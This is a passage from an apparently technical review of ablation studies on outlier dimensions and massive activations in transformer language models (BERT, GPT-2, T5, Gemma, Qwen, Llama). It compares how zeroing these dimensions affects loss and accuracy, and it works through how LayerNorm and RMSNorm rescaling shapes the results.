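| GPT-J, 6B | 6 | 55% | 10% |
| Meta, 6.7B | 6 | 35% | 13% |
| Meta, 13B | 7 | 37% | 16% |

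The smallest GPT-2 has only one outlier dimension, so its row in the table shows the effect of ablating a single dimension. Zeroing that dimension cuts the largest attention weight by more than half, although the dimension has large values in only a quarter of the layers and for 6% of the tokens. Perhaps those few tokens receive most of the attention. The table does not include perplexity, so it does not show whether this change in attention makes the model less accurate.

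GPT-2 large has two outliers by this count, so at least four of the six dimensions that Kovaleva and colleagues disabled in it were not among them. They chose dimensions by how much damage disabling them caused, which in this model evidently gives a different list from choosing by size. Macocco and colleagues also zeroed outliers as a group, but only in the last layer.

### Muting dimensions in T5 and Flan-T5

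Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties*, tested Google's T5 models and Flan-T5, the versions Google trained further to follow written instructions. These are encoder-decoder models, in which an encoder reads the input and an autoregressive decoder writes the answer. The encoder and decoder are both pre-LN.

The researchers muted a dimension by setting its LayerNorm scaling factor to zero in every layer. T5 is pre-LN, so the value stays in the residual stream and LayerNorm still includes it when computing its divisor. The other dimensions therefore reach the sublayer at their usual size, unlike in BERT.

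The muting was probably incomplete. The paper reports altering 192 parameters in T5-11B, which is one scaling factor for each of four dimensions in each of 48 layers. A T5 layer has two or three normalisation steps, so some sublayers could apparently still use those dimensions.

Zhao and colleagues picked the dimensions by their scaling factors alone, separately for encoder and decoder, so the choice did not depend on how much damage ablating them caused. They then measured average accuracy on MNLI, QNLI, RTE and SST-2 without task-specific training. Guessing would score about 46%.

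| Model | Intact | 4 random | 4 outliers | 20 outliers | 100 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small (60M) | 53.5 | 54.5 | 50.7 | | |
| T5-Base (220M) | 56.5 | 56.7 | 55.3 | | |
| T5-Large (770M) | 60.5 | 60.7 | 59.6 | | |
| T5-3B | 65.5 | 65.2 | 61.2 | | |
| T5-11B | 66.3 | 65.5 | 51.6 | | |
| Flan-T5-Small (80M) | 66.0 | 65.2 | 58.9 | 49.7 | |
| Flan-T5-Base (250M) | 81.4 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 54.8 | |
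| Flan-T5-Large (780M) | 86.1 | 86.2 | 85.9 | 83.9 | 49.6 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 87.0 | 87.1 | 84.1 | 83.3 | 50.2 |
| Flan-T5-XXL (11B) | 88.3 | 88.3 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 83.4 |

T5-11B loses 14.7 points, which is most of its margin over guessing. The other T5 results give less clear support for the researchers' statement that all sizes do significantly worse. T5-Base and T5-Large lose about one point each, roughly the standard error of the average. The intact T5-Large already scores at chance on QNLI and SST-2, half of the tasks, so its accuracy on them has little room to fall. In T5-Base, accuracy on SST-2 rose from 57% to 64% without the outliers.

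The researchers also write that outliers suddenly become crucial above 6.7 billion parameters, in line with what Dettmers and colleagues reported for GPT-type models. They could not have located such a threshold, because there is no T5 model between 3 and 11 billion parameters. T5-3B's accuracy on MNLI already falls from 50.6% to 37.8%, most of the way to chance.

Flan-T5-XXL, also an 11-billion-parameter model, loses only 1.4 points, nearly all of it on MNLI. Part of the reason may be that it has 4,096 dimensions and T5-11B has 1,024, so muting four removes a quarter as large a share. Width cannot be the whole explanation, because muting 20 dimensions in Flan-T5-XXL removes a slightly larger share than muting four in T5-11B, and the score still drops by only 1.4 points. It is unclear whether instruction tuning or some other design difference makes Flan-T5-XXL more robust.

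### One dimension at a time in Gemma and Qwen

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, came closest to repeating the BERT experiment in GPT-type models. In Gemma-2-2B-IT and Qwen-3-8B, they zeroed each dimension of the hidden state, one at a time, at every layer except the input embedding. Because the dimension is reset to zero at each of these layers, the attention updates and initial vectors that survived in GPT-2 large cannot carry its value from one layer to the next.

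They scored the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with 50 questions per subject. For each subject they ranked the dimensions by the accuracy lost, then averaged the results at each rank:

| Dimension, ranked by damage | Gemma-2-2B-IT (intact: 56.5%) | Qwen-3-8B (intact: 73.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 42.0% | 22.0% |
| 2nd | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| 5th | 50.7% | 63.4% |
| 10th | 52.4% | 69.0% |
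| 100th | 54.3% | 72.0% |

With four options per question, guessing scores 25%, so Qwen's result is a collapse, while Gemma's is a clear but partial loss. Choosing the worst of thousands of dimensions on only 50 questions exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some dimension will always look bad by luck. Luck could not produce a drop of 51 points, but it may explain the 2.3 points that Gemma loses at rank 100, since one question is worth two points.

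These dimensions were also selected for the damage that ablating them causes, but Roh and colleagues checked whether they were large as well. Using separate questions, they listed the 100 dimensions with the largest average magnitude for each subject. On average, the list contained 89% of the ten most damaging dimensions. Magnitude is therefore a good way to narrow the search for damaging dimensions, but most large dimensions must be fairly harmless, since only a handful do serious damage in either model.

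In the two subjects examined most closely, dimension 334 was the largest in Gemma. In one biology question, its value averaged 2,048 across layers at the start-of-text token, and between 130 and 147 at words such as "biology" and "Krebs". It therefore behaves like both an outlier dimension and a massive activation. Zeroing it everywhere removes both, whereas Sun and colleagues intervened only on the massive activations.

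Exam scores also measure something different from loss. A model could become unable to answer with a single letter and still predict ordinary text reasonably well, or the reverse. None of these experiments gives the loss of a GPT-type model after zeroing one dimension of the residual stream at every layer, so no result from a newer model is directly comparable to the 0.2 for GPT-2 large.

### Does size make GPT-2 large robust?

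Kovaleva and colleagues suggested that size might explain why GPT-2 large withstands the removal of one dimension, but they did not test this. The model is much bigger than ELECTRA, XLNet and BART, which have 110 to 140 million parameters. Their own BERT results give the explanation little support. BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base, yet removing the outlier that matters most raises its loss by 0.94, compared with 1.03 in BERT-base.

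The later studies don't show a consistent benefit from size either. Ablating four outliers degrades T5-11B far more than any smaller T5, but among the Flan-T5 models, the smallest degrades most. Qwen-3-8B has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 large, and ablating one dimension can still make it collapse.

Model size might matter indirectly. Dettmers and colleagues found more outlier dimensions in models that predict text better, which are mostly the larger ones. If these dimensions can compensate for one another, ablating one should do less damage in a model with six or seven than in a model with two. This would fit GPT-2 large, where ablating one dimension has little effect but ablating six has an enormous effect, but it fits Qwen badly.

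The small effect in GPT-2 large seems more likely to be due to the incomplete ablation than to the model's size. Running the same test on the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, would help distinguish the two explanations. The ablation should hurt the small model much more if size protects GPT-2 large, but should have little effect on either model if the operation is too weak.

### The experiments side by side

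| Study | Model | Dimensions zeroed | Operation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | GPT-2 large | 1 | Feed-forward weights that write to it, all layers | Loss 3.0 to 3.2 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | GPT-2 large | 6 | Same | Perplexity up more than 300 times |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | XLNet | 2 | LayerNorm scaling factor and bias, all layers | Loss 5.2 to 8.4 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | ELECTRA generator | 2 | Same | Loss 4.8 to 8.1 |
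| Kovaleva and colleagues | BART | 2 | Same, encoder only | Summarisation loss 3.1 to 4.4 |
| Dettmers and colleagues | GPT-2, 117M | 1 | Input to attention, each layer separately | Largest attention weight 45% to 19% |
| Dettmers and colleagues | GPT-type models up to 13B | Up to 7 | Hidden states, with the change carried forward | Perplexity up 600 to 1,000% |
| Zhao and colleagues | T5-11B | 4 each in encoder and decoder | LayerNorm scaling factor, all layers | Accuracy 66.3% to 51.6% |
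| Zhao and colleagues | Flan-T5-XXL | 4 each in encoder and decoder | Same | Accuracy 88.3% to 86.9% |
| Qin and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1 unit | Output of one component in one layer | Perplexity 17.9 to 18.5 at most |
| Qin and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 units | Same | Perplexity 17.9 to 1.6 million |
| Roh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B-IT | 1 (worst per subject) | Hidden state, every layer | MMLU 56.5% to 42.0% |
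| Roh and colleagues | Qwen-3-8B | 1 (worst per subject) | Same | MMLU 73.3% to 22.0% |

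## Why do some studies find that zeroing these dimensions does little?

Two studies from 2021 seem to contradict the BERT results. One found that a sentiment classifier works as well without RoBERTa's dimensions 77 and 588 as with them, although zeroing the same two dimensions inside the model multiplies its perplexity by about 350. The other found that the largest dimensions in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet have almost no influence on the predicted word. Both studies zeroed dimensions at or near the end of the computation. This explains much of the disagreement but not all of it, because zeroing BERT's two outliers in only the first layer is also nearly harmless, even though eleven layers follow.

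### Zeroing the vectors after the model has run

The classifier result comes from *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao took hidden states from each layer of BERT and RoBERTa and set the outlier positions in them to zero, which they call clipping. They then averaged the vectors of each sentence and trained a linear classifier on the averages, leaving the language model itself unchanged. They trained one classifier per layer and reported the best, in percent correct:

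| Task | BERT, intact | BERT, clipped | RoBERTa, intact | RoBERTa, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 85.9 | 85.4 | 88.4 | 88.7 |
| IMDB (the same, with longer reviews) | 86.8 | 86.4 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| SST-5 (five grades from negative to positive) | 46.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 47.0 |

No score changes by more than half a point. A fine-tuned BERT loses about 20 points on some tasks, including SST-2, when both its outlier dimensions are zeroed in every layer, so an easier task can't explain the small changes.

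The main difference is that the researchers clipped the vectors only after the model had run, so RoBERTa computed the other 766 numbers in each vector with its outliers in place. If dimension 588 affects which tokens attend to each other in layer 3, that effect is already in the other numbers when the researchers clip the vector. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model could have produced those numbers without the outliers.

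A second difference is that the classifier was trained on clipped vectors, so it never came to depend on the missing dimensions. BERT can adapt in the same way. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed both outliers before fine-tuning, its SST-2 score fell by only 1.7 points. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao could have separated the two explanations by training a classifier on intact vectors and clipping only the test vectors, but they do not report doing so.

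### Why similarity scores rise

Clipping actually improved the results of two other tests, both of which use cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Each dimension contributes one term to this sum, and a dimension with very large values can outweigh all the others. Timkey and van Schijndel measured the contributions for random pairs of tokens. In BERT's eleventh layer, the average cosine is 0.51, and a single dimension accounts for 88% of it. When they removed that dimension and recalculated the cosines, the new values explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. Cosine similarity between tokens in that layer therefore depends almost entirely on one of the 768 dimensions.

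One of the two tests is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For 5,428 sentence pairs, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao judged the meaning to be the same whenever the cosine between the word's two vectors exceeded a threshold. Guessing scores 50% on this test, and clipping raised the best accuracy from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa.

Part of this gain may come from the choice of thresholds. The researchers tried only nine, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the intact RoBERTa did best at 0.9, the highest. Because the outliers push most cosines towards 1, a threshold such as 0.95 might have worked even better. After clipping, the best threshold was 0.6, well inside the range. A distilled RoBERTa (a smaller model trained to imitate the original) gained the most, from 63.7% to 66.7%, and its best threshold also fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

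The other test, which needs no threshold, measures the rank correlation between the cosine similarity of two averaged sentence vectors and human ratings of the sentences' similarity. Clipping raised the correlation for both models on all seven datasets. BERT's rose from 58.6 to 63.1 (out of 100) on STS-B and from 61.2 to 67.0 on another dataset, but by only 0.3 on a third. The researchers picked the best layer separately before and after clipping, which makes the smallest gains hard to interpret. A distilled BERT got worse on five of the seven datasets, falling from 59.7 to 56.6 on STS-B, so the outlier dimension is evidently useful for judging similarity in at least one model.

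Standardising vectors can improve similarity scores without deleting any dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted each dimension's mean and divided by its standard deviation, so that an outlier no longer counted for more than other dimensions. The cosines then agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in every layer of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, except the early layers of BERT. Clipping therefore probably improves similarity scores because cosine similarity gives large values too much weight. This has little bearing on whether the model needs those values to predict text.

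### Zeroing one dimension near the output

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested prediction, and they zeroed dimensions while the model was running. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Here P(w) is the probability the intact model gives token w, and Q(w) is the probability after the ablation. The divergence is the average extra loss the ablated model would have on tokens sampled from the intact model's predictions, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the intact model is almost certain of a word and the ablated model gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is about ln 2, or 0.69.

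The influence of dimension i in layer ℓ of a model f is the average divergence over n inputs:

$$I(i,\ell,f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s\in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[P_f(s)\,\big\|\,P_f\big(s \mid f_\ell^{\,i}(s)=0\big)\right]$$

The expression after the vertical bar means that the researchers set dimension i of layer ℓ to zero for input s. They calculated I for every dimension in each of the last four layers, using 10,000 predictions per model on Wikipedia text. KL divergence is above zero whenever the predictions change, even if they improve. A near-zero result is therefore stronger evidence that zeroing a dimension is harmless than an unchanged loss, where gains and losses could cancel out.

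In GPT-2's final layer, three dimensions supply 97% of the average cosine similarity, and in XLNet's a single dimension supplies 97%. Zeroing these dimensions hardly changed the predictions. In BERT's final layer, one dimension supplies 69%, and the mismatch between its size and its influence was smaller. Rogue dimensions therefore have far less influence than their size suggests, but the paper notes that ablating one often changes the predictions more than ablating an ordinary dimension.

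The published plots show each dimension's influence as a share of its layer's total, without the underlying divergences. Readers can use them to rank the 768 dimensions within a layer, but not to tell whether zeroing a dimension in layer 9 does more harm than zeroing it in layer 12. That comparison would have directly tested whether the damage grows when more layers follow.

### What the GPT-2 ablation removes

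Timkey and van Schijndel write that they set the "appropriate" LayerNorm scaling factor and bias to zero. In BERT and XLNet, this is clearly the LayerNorm that produces the layer's output. They don't specify which one they mean in GPT-2, where LayerNorm acts only on copies of the residual stream.

For the last layer, the ablation was probably applied at the final LayerNorm. The experiments used the Hugging Face version of GPT-2, which returns the last layer's vector after that LayerNorm. Setting a scaling factor and bias to zero there removes exactly one of the 768 inputs to the unembedding matrix, as the formula requires. For layers 9 to 11, changing a LayerNorm parameter would zero only one sublayer's input, so the GPT-2 results for those layers may come from a weaker ablation than the formula implies.

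It may still seem strange that removing a value of about 180, as in XLNet, leaves the predictions almost unchanged. The explanation lies in how a model turns its last vector h into probabilities:

$$z_w = \sum_i U_{wi}\,h_i, \qquad p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

U is the unembedding matrix and z is each token's score (some models also add a fixed bias per token, which doesn't affect the argument). Zeroing dimension j subtracts U_wj h_j from the score of token w. If U_wj is the same for every token, all the scores fall by the same amount and the probabilities don't change, however large h_j is. When h_j is 180 and two tokens' weights differ by 0.001, zeroing the dimension shifts their scores by 0.18 relative to each other, which changes their odds by a factor of 1.2. A weight difference of 0.05 would change the odds about 8,000-fold. The tiny effect in XLNet therefore implies that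 the weights for this dimension are nearly equal across the tokens to which the model gives high probability.

BERT has an additional step between the last hidden state and the token scores, with its own weight matrix, nonlinear function and LayerNorm. In this step, a change in one dimension can affect all the others, which may be why the mismatch is smaller in BERT.

Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that rogue dimensions do not drive the model's behaviour. Their final-layer results support this only for the last step, from hidden state to prediction. The same value could still affect an attention sublayer in the middle of the network, which applies different weights to it. Zeroing two dimensions in every layer of XLNet raises perplexity about 25-fold, but Kovaleva and colleagues chose those two because zeroing them damages the model. The two may not include the dimension with the value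 of 180, so it is unclear whether both XLNet results involve the same dimension.

### Zeroing BERT's outliers in only some layers

Kovaleva and colleagues varied the number of layers directly. They zeroed dimensions 308 and 381 together in BERT-base, with the method they used for the whole model, but only in some of the output LayerNorms:

| Layers | Masked-word loss | Perplexity | Increase in loss |
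|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 10.0 | |
| 1 | 2.33 | 10.3 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 2.40 | 11.0 | 0.10 |
| 11 and 12 | 2.67 | 14.4 | 0.37 |
| 9 to 12 | 2.81 | 16.6 | 0.51 |
| 7 to 12 | 2.87 | 17.6 | 0.57 |
| 1 to 12 | 4.53 | 92.8 | 2.23 |

The loss grows with the number of layers, but very unevenly. Extending the ablation from the last four layers to the last six adds only 0.06, while extending it to all twelve adds another 1.66, almost three times the total damage from the last six.

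The small effect in layer 12 fits the explanation for the other two studies, because only the prediction step still uses the altered vector. Puccetti and colleagues suggest the same reason for the lower loss they found when they zeroed dimension 308 in the last layer. However, zeroing 308 in layer 12 may do little partly because its value is probably smaller there. Its scaling factor is 0.273 in layer 12 and 1.671 in layer 11, so the same normalised input comes out about six times smaller in layer 12, before LayerNorm adds the bias.

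Layer 1 needs a different explanation because the change passes through all the later layers. Those layers most likely restore the value, as they seem to do when the outlier positions in the input embeddings are zero. In that test, Kovaleva and colleagues still found abnormally large values in later hidden states. The output LayerNorm of layer 2 alone adds a bias of −0.678 at dimension 308.

Zeroing the dimension in one layer removes it only until a later layer restores it, while zeroing it in all twelve removes it again each time. This could explain why the damage rises sharply when the dimension is zeroed in twelve layers instead of six. But the early layers might also depend more on the outliers. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the outliers in layers 7 to 12, layer 7 still received a vector produced by six intact layers.

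The missing experiment is to zero the outlier dimensions in layers 1 to 6 only. If the loss stayed low, restoring their values halfway through the network would be enough to prevent the damage. If the loss were high, it would mean that the first half of the network depends on the outliers to compute the other dimensions correctly. Single-layer tests by Puccetti and colleagues already suggest that it matters which layers are zeroed as well as how many, since the damage from zeroing dimensions 308 and 381 peaked in different layers.

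### Where each study zeroed the dimensions

In this table, "before" means the ablation changes the residual stream before it enters a LayerNorm, and "after" means the ablation changes a LayerNorm's output.

| Study and model | What they zeroed | Layers | Before or after LayerNorm | Do later layers receive the change? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues, BERT-base | 308 and 381 | All 12 | After | Yes | Loss 2.30 to 4.53 |
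| Kovaleva and colleagues, BERT-base | 308 and 381 | Layer 1 | After | Yes, but they can restore the value | Loss 2.30 to 2.33 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues, BERT-base | 308 and 381 | Layer 12 | After | No, only the prediction step does | Loss 2.30 to 2.40 |
| Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, RoBERTa | 77 and 588 in extracted vectors | One at a time | After | No | SST-2 accuracy 88.4% to 88.7% |
| Timkey and van Schijndel, XLNet | Each dimension separately | Layer 12 (also 9 to 11) | After | Not from layer 12 | Almost no change from the largest dimension in layer 12 |
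| Timkey and van Schijndel, GPT-2 | Each dimension separately | Layer 12 (also 9 to 11) | Probably after | Not from layer 12 | Almost no change from the largest dimensions in layer 12 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues, GPT-2 large | Feed-forward weights that write to one dimension | All 36 | Before | Yes | Loss 3.0 to 3.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, T5-11B | Scaling factors of four dimensions each in encoder and decoder | All | After | Only in sublayer inputs; the stream keeps the value | Accuracy 66.3% to 51.6% |
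| Roh and colleagues, Qwen-3-8B | One dimension of the hidden state | All | Before | Yes | MMLU 73.3% to 22.0% |

Both studies zeroed dimensions 77 and 588 in RoBERTa, and the position of the ablation explains their different results well, though retraining the classifier probably contributed too. The position is also consistent with the small effects in the final layers of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet.

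Layer position can't explain the small effect in GPT-2 large, because the ablation covered every layer. Incomplete removal of the value is still the more likely cause there. Layer position also can't explain why Qwen-3-8B collapses and Gemma-2-2B-IT does not, since Roh and colleagues zeroed one dimension in every layer of both models.

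## How does zeroing one dimension change all the others?

LayerNorm divides a vector by its standard deviation, and a single huge coordinate can account for most of that standard deviation. Zeroing that coordinate therefore enlarges the other numbers at the next normalisation, so it may change all 768 inputs to the next sublayer instead of one. This can happen immediately, later or not at all, depending on where the coordinate is zeroed relative to the normalisation, so the same ablation can have different effects in BERT and GPT-2.

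### The arithmetic for one large value

Take a vector of 768 numbers in which one has the value a and the other 767 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The mean and variance of the whole vector are

$$\mu = \frac{a}{768}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{a^2+767}{768}-\frac{a^2}{768^2} = \frac{767}{768}\left(1+\frac{a^2}{768}\right)$$

After a is set to zero, the mean is 0 and the variance is 767/768, so the standard deviation is almost exactly 1. Dividing the old standard deviation by the new one gives the factor k by which the other coordinates grow:

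$$k = \sqrt{1+\frac{a^2}{768}}$$

| Value a | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised value of a | Growth of the others when a becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.0 | Under 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.06 | 9.4 | 1.06 times |
| 60 | 0.08 | 2.38 | 25.1 | 2.4 times |
| 3,000 | 3.9 | 108 | 27.7 | 108 times |

These figures leave out the learned scaling factors and biases. The biases don't grow with the rest, so they also become smaller relative to the signal.

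The mean hardly matters when a is 60. When a is 3,000, subtracting the mean of 3.9 makes nearly all the other coordinates negative, and dividing by the standard deviation of 108 leaves most of them between −0.055 and −0.018. After a is set to zero, most of them lie between −2 and 2.

The usual control, shown in the first row of the table, zeroes a random ordinary dimension. This rescales the others by less than a tenth of a percent, so the control shows that outliers are special but not whether the harm comes from losing the outlier or from enlarging the other dimensions.

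Changing a large value slightly has little effect on the other coordinates. For example, replacing 60 with 58 enlarges them by 2.8%. This is why mean ablation usually disturbs the normaliser far less than zeroing does.

The effect depends on the size of the outlier relative to the other coordinates. If their standard deviation is 2, zeroing an outlier of 60 has the same effect as zeroing one of 30 in the example. An outlier has to be about 28 times their typical size (the square root of 768) before zeroing it enlarges them by 40%. Zeroing a value of 6, the quantisation threshold used by Dettmers and colleagues, enlarges them by only 2% if their standard deviation is 1, so a dimension can count as an outlier and have almost no rescaling effect.

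### RMSNorm and vectors with several large values

Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}x_j^2}}$$

With RMSNorm, the growth factor for the same example vector is √(1 + a²/767), which is again 2.4 for a = 60 and 108 for a = 3,000. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) explain why LayerNorm and RMSNorm are so similar. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes the part of a vector that points in the direction (1, 1, …, 1). They ran a million Wikipedia tokens through seven GPT-type models and found that the hidden states were nearly perpendicular to that direction in all except GPT-2 XL, so there was little to remove.

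Both methods then stretch or shrink the vector to a fixed length, √m, before applying the scaling factors. The squares of the 768 normalised numbers therefore always add up to 768. In the example, the outlier, which is 60 before normalisation, accounts for 82% of that total. The other 767 numbers account for the remaining 18%, which rises to 100% when the outlier is removed.

If a vector has several outliers and only one is zeroed, the others keep the divisor large. Suppose two coordinates have the value 60 and the other 766 have a typical size of 1. Zeroing one outlier enlarges the ordinary coordinates by a factor of only 1.35, but zeroing both enlarges them by a factor of 3.2. Rescaling could therefore do much more damage when both are zeroed than the separate effects of zeroing each one would suggest.

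Rescaling may partly explain why zeroing both outliers in BERT-base does so much more harm than zeroing either one. It might also contribute to the difference between removing one dimension and six in GPT-2 large. Recording the standard deviation at each LayerNorm during these ablations would be an easy way to check.

### Direct contribution and rescaling

Zeroing a value before normalisation has two consequences for whatever reads the vector. Consider one number q that a sublayer computes as a weighted sum of its normalised inputs y, with weights w, in a model with RMSNorm. When dimension j becomes zero, q changes by

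$$\Delta q = \underbrace{-\,w_j\,y_j}_{\text{direct contribution lost}} \;+\; \underbrace{(k-1)\sum_{i\neq j} w_i\,y_i}_{\text{rescaling effect}}$$

Suppose the outlier contributes −5 to q and the other dimensions together contribute 1, for a total of −4. With k = 2.4, the ablation removes the −5 and rescales the 1 to 2.4. The total rises by 6.4, of which 5 comes from removing the outlier and 1.4 from rescaling the other dimensions.

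If w_j is zero, the sublayer doesn't use the outlier directly, but zeroing the outlier still changes q through the second term. Removing a dimension can therefore be harmful even when its value affects later computation only through the normaliser.

Some components of GPT-2 small act almost entirely through this rescaling effect. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last feed-forward sublayer, where a neuron is one entry in the sublayer's internal vector. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, once with the final LayerNorm recalculated as usual and once with its divisor held at the original value to exclude the rescaling effect.

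For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed made little difference to the measured effect. For six "entropy neurons", it removed much of the effect, leaving only a small fraction in some cases. These neurons write almost exclusively in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. They lengthen the vector, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number and the differences between token scores shrink. The model becomes less confident but usually predicts the same token.

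In GPT-2 small, the divisor also matters for larger components that have no such specialised role. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) subtracted the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention sublayer) from the final residual stream and recalculated the score of the correct token. They compared the resulting change with the estimate from a common shortcut that keeps the original divisor. The shortcut's error was 49% of the average effect (95% interval 30% to 66%), and it was zero in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

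Neither study zeroed an outlier dimension, and both examined only the final normalisation, which no attention or feed-forward sublayer follows. Rescaling at that point mainly changes the model's confidence. If the final LayerNorm enlarges every difference between token scores 2.4 times, odds of 2.7 to 1 between two tokens become 11 to 1, but the ranking stays the same (apart from the effect of LayerNorm's fixed biases). Earlier in the network, rescaled inputs pass through attention and the nonlinear step in the feed-forward sublayer, so the effects are harder to predict.

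### Tracing the change through a BERT layer

Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed dimension 308 by setting its scaling factor and bias to zero in BERT's output LayerNorm. LayerNorm applies these two parameters after calculating the mean and standard deviation from the full vector, so the other 767 outputs keep their values.

In the next layer, the attention sublayer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to set the attention weights, then uses those weights to average the values. BERT computes all three vectors from the hidden state without normalising it again. At first, the ablation therefore only removes dimension 308's direct contribution to each query, key and value.

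The rescaling happens one step after the zeroing, when the layer adds the attention update to the hidden state and normalises the sum. Dimension 308 now contains only the attention update, so the standard deviation is smaller and LN₁ enlarges the other coordinates. The feed-forward sublayer receives these enlarged values. LN₂ then normalises again and sets dimension 308 back to zero, and the process repeats in the next layer.

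How much the other coordinates grow depends on the scaling factors, because these set the size of the outlier that the ablation removes. Kovaleva and colleagues don't report the normalised values at dimensions 308 and 381, but if we assume values for them, we can roughly estimate the growth from their table of weights. The estimate below assumes that all other dimensions have the layer's average scaling factor and that the outlier's bias adds to its size. It ignores the attention update.

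| Dimension zeroed | Scaling factor (layer average) | Growth of the others if the normalised value is 10 | Growth if it is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 308 in layer 11 | 1.671 (0.817) | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 381 in layer 6 | 0.411 (0.832) | 1.02 times | 1.14 times |

These layers are among those where Puccetti and colleagues found single-layer ablation most damaging. Rescaling could cause much of the damage from zeroing 308. The output LayerNorm has already shrunk the value of 381 so much that zeroing it should barely change the next divisor, unless its normalised value is close to the maximum of 27.7. The harm from zeroing 381 therefore more likely comes from losing its direct contribution.

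### Tracing the change through a GPT-2 layer

In GPT-2, zeroing an outlier in the residual stream reduces the standard deviation that LN₁ divides by, which makes the values in all the other dimensions larger. The queries, keys and values therefore lose the outlier's contribution and receive larger contributions from the other dimensions.

Attention scores can change even more than the vectors, because each score is the dot product of a query and a key. If zeroing an outlier makes both grow 2.4 times, the score grows about 5.7 times (ignoring biases). Enlarging all of a token's scores by the same factor concentrates its attention on fewer tokens.

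This prediction helps interpret the attention experiment by Dettmers and colleagues, in which zeroing the outliers halved the average largest attention weight. Rescaling alone should have increased that weight, so losing the outliers' direct contribution must have had the stronger effect, or the only effect if the team zeroed them after normalisation.

The attention and feed-forward sublayers add their updates to the unnormalised residual stream. Larger inputs to these sublayers generally produce larger updates, so the new updates are larger than usual relative to what earlier layers added. The zeroed value also affects every later normalisation unless a later sublayer restores it.

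In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. Usually, one or two early sublayers write the huge value, and later ones typically add 100 to 1,000 times less at the same dimension. Near the end, one or a few sublayers cancel it by writing a value of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the value appears at the fourth of 64 sublayers and disappears at the 62nd.

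This cancellation may cause another side effect. If an experimenter zeroes the massive activation early and the late sublayer still writes the huge negative value that normally cancels it, that negative value remains just before the final normalisation. The late sublayer may not write that value, because its input has changed too, so experimenters who zero the activation only once should check whether it does.

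Zeroing a massive activation changes the rest of the vector drastically. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that after the early sublayers of Llama 2 7B write the huge values, the hidden states of all affected tokens point in almost the same direction. Normalisation leaves a few large numbers and makes the others almost zero, so the sublayers receive nearly the same input for every affected token. Zeroing all the huge values would let the token's own content reach sublayers that normally receive almost none of it.

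### Scaling GPT-2's dimension 447 after normalisation

An experimenter can avoid the immediate rescaling by changing the value after LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation. The forum post *the curious case of the bos token* does this with dimension 447 of GPT-2 small, which reaches about 3,000 at the first token. LayerNorm shrinks this value roughly 100-fold, as expected when one dimension accounts for almost all of the standard deviation.

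The author scaled the normalised value up and down by an increment of 0.1, only at the first token, and recorded how much attention later tokens paid to that token. Scaling it up increased this attention for 99.9% of combinations of head and position in layers 4 to 11. Scaling it down reduced the attention. The other 767 inputs were unchanged, so this is evidence that the dimension contributes directly to the attention.

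The reason lies in the formula for an attention score. Changing the normalised value at 447 by δ changes the score that a later token gives the first one by

$$\Delta s = \frac{\delta\; q\cdot W_K[447]}{\sqrt{64}}$$

Here q is the later token's query, W_K[447] is the row of the key matrix that multiplies dimension 447, and 64 is the number of dimensions in each head. The post shows that from layer 4 onwards, almost all queries have a positive product with this row. The keys of later tokens mostly point the other way. The first token's key is shorter than the others, so it attracts attention through its direction rather than its length.

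The scores change in proportion to δ, so setting the normalised value to zero should reduce the first token's score wherever a small increase raised it, and by far more, since the value drops by about 28. The experiment doesn't show how much worse the model's predictions would become. It used a short prompt about a sale, although the queries followed a similar pattern with a longer prompt. The post reports the same trend for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2.

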